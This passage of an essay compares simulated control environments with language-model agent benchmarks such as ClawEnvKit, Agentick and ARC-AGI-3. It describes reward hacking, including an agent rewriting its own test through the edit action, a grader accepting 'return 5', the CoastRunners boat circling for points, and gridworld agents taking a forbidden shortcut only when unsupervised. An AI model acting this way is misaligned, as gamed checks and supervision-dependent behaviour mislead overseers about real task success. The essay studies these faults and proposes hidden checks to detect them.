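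Roitman's code-repair environment has four actions: `view`, `edit`, `run_tests` and `submit`. But `edit` accepts any Python program that fits in a file as the file's new contents, so the agent has far more than four options. The environment runs that program when it runs the test. The agent has no action for changing the test, but it could use `edit` to write a file that rewrites the test as soon as Python loads it. The environment reruns the test at every step, so the altered version would apply from the next step on.

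### Infinite for the agent, finite for the builder

Li, Li and colleagues propose a different definition for environments such as the email service. In *ClawEnvKit* they argue that an agent that reads emails, calls online services and remembers long conversations faces a state space that is effectively infinite. The builder's side is finite, because the whole environment consists of a few small databases and the data in them at the start. They therefore don't specify the states at all. An environment is

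$$E = (P, M, C),$$

where $P$ is the task in ordinary language, $M$ is the interface and $C$ is the evaluation. The interface consists of the tools and a log $\mathcal{O}$, in which the service records every call and its result. The evaluation is a set of checks $c_i$, each worth between 0 and 1, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. A trajectory $\sigma$ then scores

$$R(\sigma, E) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(\sigma, \mathcal{O}).$$

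The question about the lamps could have three checks: a reply went to the customer's address (weight 0.3), the reply gives the right date (0.3), and a language model finds it clear and polite (0.4). An agent that passes the first two and gets half credit on the third scores 0.8. An agent that only writes "I have replied to the customer" gets no credit on the first check, because the log contains no such email.

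The benchmark built on this definition also gives recovery from errors a fifth of the weight, and sets the score to 0 if the agent breaks a safety rule. With full marks for recovery, the agent above would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84, or 0 if it had also forwarded the customer's message to a forbidden address.

This definition is practical because a language model can write a task, a list of tools and a set of checks without working out what happens in every state. ClawEnvKit produced its 1,040 environments this way for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each.

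The contrast between infinite and finite is less convincing. The long conversation is part of the agent's memory, and a CartPole agent that recorded its history would also have an unlimited number of possible records. The database also has many possible states, since every possible reply leaves a different message in the outbox. The builder can handle them all with one rule, "add the message to the outbox", just as a few equations cover every position of the pole. In this respect the email service is more like CartPole than like a shell, where the agent can write new rules while it works.

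The difference lies in the evaluation. One line of code can determine whether the pole in CartPole is still up, but ClawEnvKit needs a language model to judge whether a reply is clear, and that judgment can count for at most 55% of the checks' total weight. Before accepting an environment, ClawEnvKit also uses a language model to look for impossible demands, such as a request for tomorrow's emails. The builder of a small enough game can instead have a program search for a winning sequence of actions.

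### A reward that stands in for the goal

The reward in the code-repair example is neither "tamper-proof" nor "perfectly aligned", though Roitman describes it as both because it comes from running real tests. The agent can change the test as described above, and the grader has the same weaknesses as with `calc.py`: it accepts `return 5` and searches pytest's output for the word "failed".

These faults can be repaired, but the research report has a deeper problem because grading it requires knowledge of the subject. A program can score CartPole without being able to balance a pole, but grading a report on electric buses takes some knowledge of buses, cities and evidence. According to *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents on office-style tasks, a stronger model usually grades documents and presentations. That isn't possible when the agent being tested is already the strongest model available.

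### Whether the world waits is a choice

The last row of the table separates the two kinds of environment least clearly. A person playing on an Atari console in 1980 had to react in time, and today's agents are spared this only because the emulator advances when a program tells it to.

Designers make the same choice for language-model agents. *GTAGym* (2026) tests them on a modern 3D game that they control by keyboard and mouse. By default, the game pauses while the model thinks and runs only while it acts. The agent chooses how long to hold each key, up to one second, and then receives a new screenshot. The paper also examines performance without the pause. For the research report, a designer could keep the web from changing while the agent works by giving it a saved copy.

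### Agentick: the same puzzles for both kinds of agent

The remaining condition concerns the agent. In control research, a score usually measures how much a program has learned from practice in the test environment. A language model typically gets no such practice before the test, but it has knowledge from its training text. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) tested both kinds of agent on the same tasks, which shows the effects of this difference.

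Agentick has 37 tasks on small grids, such as mazes, sliding puzzles and herding sheep, each at four levels of difficulty. They all use the Gymnasium interface, and every agent plays the same 25 seeds of each task and level. The score is

$$\frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{random agent's return}}{\text{reference return} - \text{random agent's return}},$$

where the return is the total reward in an episode. The reference comes from a program written specially to solve each task. Random play therefore scores 0 and the reference program scores 1. If random play earns 2 points, the reference program 12 and the agent 5, the agent's score is 0.3.

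Berseth trained the control-style agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each task and level had its own agent, trained for 2 million steps, for a total of 148 agents and 296 million steps. Together the agents scored 0.287. GPT-5 mini, a small language model from 2025 with no training on these tasks, scored 0.309.

The two results are almost equal, but they vary differently with difficulty. The table shows success rates in per cent. The last row is for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that Berseth trained on 250,000 moves made by the reference programs.

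| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 60.6 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the tasks | 64.7 | 46.7 | 36.9 | 30.3 |

PPO beat GPT-5 mini on the easy versions and lost to it on the others. PPO also scored highest of any agent on the multiplayer tasks, while GPT-5 mini led on tasks that require adapting to new or changing rules.

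GPT-5 mini had already been trained on an enormous amount of text that very likely included discussions of mazes and sliding puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show that it needs no training while PPO needs 296 million steps. Pages of text and steps in a maze have no common unit, so nobody can give the two agents equal amounts of training. The agents also received different inputs, small greyscale pictures for PPO and grids of characters for GPT-5 mini. Berseth acknowledges that the comparison matches neither computing power nor inputs.

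The two scores also depend on different decisions by the tester. PPO's score rose with more training, from 0.226 after 500,000 steps per agent to 0.287 after 2 million, with smaller gains towards the end. A language model's score depends on the harness. Berseth tried a plain harness, which asks only for the number of the next action, and a reasoning harness, which asks the model to think briefly first. The reasoning harness multiplied the untrained Qwen models' scores by 3 to 10, raising Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.023 to 0.228.

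After training on the 250,000 moves, the same model scored about the same with the plain harness (0.447) as with the one that prompted it to think first (0.444). A low score for a model that hasn't been trained on the task may therefore mean that the harness didn't elicit what the model could already do. This possibility hardly arises for an agent trained from scratch in its environment.

Agentick shows that a language model can be tested on simulated control tasks, but it doesn't show that office work resembles those tasks. Its tasks are turn-based grid puzzles with a short list of actions and a known way to win, and Berseth lists open-ended settings among the things Agentick doesn't represent.

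### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 small puzzle games, is a borderline case because it is built like a control task but has the demands of an open-ended one. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the game changes only in response to its actions. Depending on the game, the agent can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, so it never has more than 4,102 possible actions.

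The designers can map the states of a game, which nobody could do for a shell. Their software tries the available actions from each state and detects when two different routes lead to the same one. For the first level of one game, it calculated that a player who moves at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning. The limit for accepting a level was 1 in 10,000, but the designers tolerate some lucky wins on opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

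However, the agent learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists what an agent has to discover: what each action does, which object it controls, and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from text is of limited help. They do assume some understanding of the world, for example that objects persist and that things fall.

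The scoring also rules out the way control agents usually learn. If a good human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent earns $(h/a)^2$ of the credit, up to a small bonus for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. On the official leaderboard, the test stops an agent at five times the human number, where it would earn only 4%. For a level that takes a human 50 actions, the limit is 250, whereas each PPO agent in Agentick had 2 million steps.

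Scores were below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026 and have since risen almost to the maximum. The intermediate results are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November results are from ARC Prize's list of results.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
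| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A score of 100% requires completing every level of every game about as efficiently as the human players. Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent model, scores 2.8% on the games, though it solves 89% of ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that don't involve interaction.

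The two September results come from the same model. In one set-up, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the harness preserved its reasoning from earlier turns and compressed long conversations. The model scored 37 points higher in the second set-up, even with a lower reasoning effort and at a lower cost ($19,000 against $26,000). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

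Memory is important here because an agent can't work out the rules from a single picture, and if it forgets its experiments it has to repeat them. Memory would make no difference in CartPole, where the latest observation is enough to choose the next action.

Another question is which harnesses are fair. The ARC Prize Foundation at first planned to use none for its official scores. One reason was an experiment in which a harness designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, now accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the companies report their settings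 and costs clearly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score also depended on a special adapter of this kind.

The similarity to control tasks may have helped scores rise so quickly. The game engine runs at over 1,000 frames per second, and a program can check every solution, so a company could generate similar games in bulk and train on them. The foundation warned of this at launch and believes that something like it happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention the code. No one outside the companies can tell how much such training contributed to the current scores. Such training would be much harder for research reports, because no program can check them.

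### The boat that never finished

A defender of the comparison can reply that control tasks had the same faults. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

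*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built this gap between the reward and the intended goal into its design. Each of its eight small environments gives the agent a reward and also has a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. In four of them the two differ. One of these has a shortcut that the agent isn't supposed to take. The reward penalizes the shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the performance function always penalizes it. Two standard learning algorithms mostly took the longer route when supervised and the shortcut when not, years before anyone measured evaluation awareness in language models.

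Researchers often gave control agents some knowledge too, by building it into the reward. After 500,000 training steps, the PPO agents in Agentick scored 0.074 with a reward only at the end of each episode and 0.226 with extra rewards for progress along the way.

This reply is right about the history. CartPole is an exception because its only goal is a balanced pole. When a designer wants the agent to do something other than score points, such as win a boat race, a simulated game can have the same problem as a coding test. The four conditions therefore don't neatly separate the two kinds of environment, and each condition has to be checked for each environment.

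The fault is the same, but the remedy used in the gridworlds doesn't carry over. The gridworld designers could write an exact performance function because they knew every state and which ones they wanted. Nobody can write such a function for a report on electric buses, and if someone could, they would use it as the grader.

The practice of keeping a second measure that the agent can't see does carry over. In the code-repair folder, this could be a hundred hidden sums. If an agent passes the visible test in 90 of 100 runs and the hidden sums in only 70, then in at least 20 runs it passed the visible test without repairing the code correctly, whether it cheated or made an honest mistake. For the report, the second measure has to be something like an expert who checks the sources of a random sample. That is slower, and experts will sometimes disagree, but it can show whether the agent wrote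 a better report or only one that the grading model scored higher.
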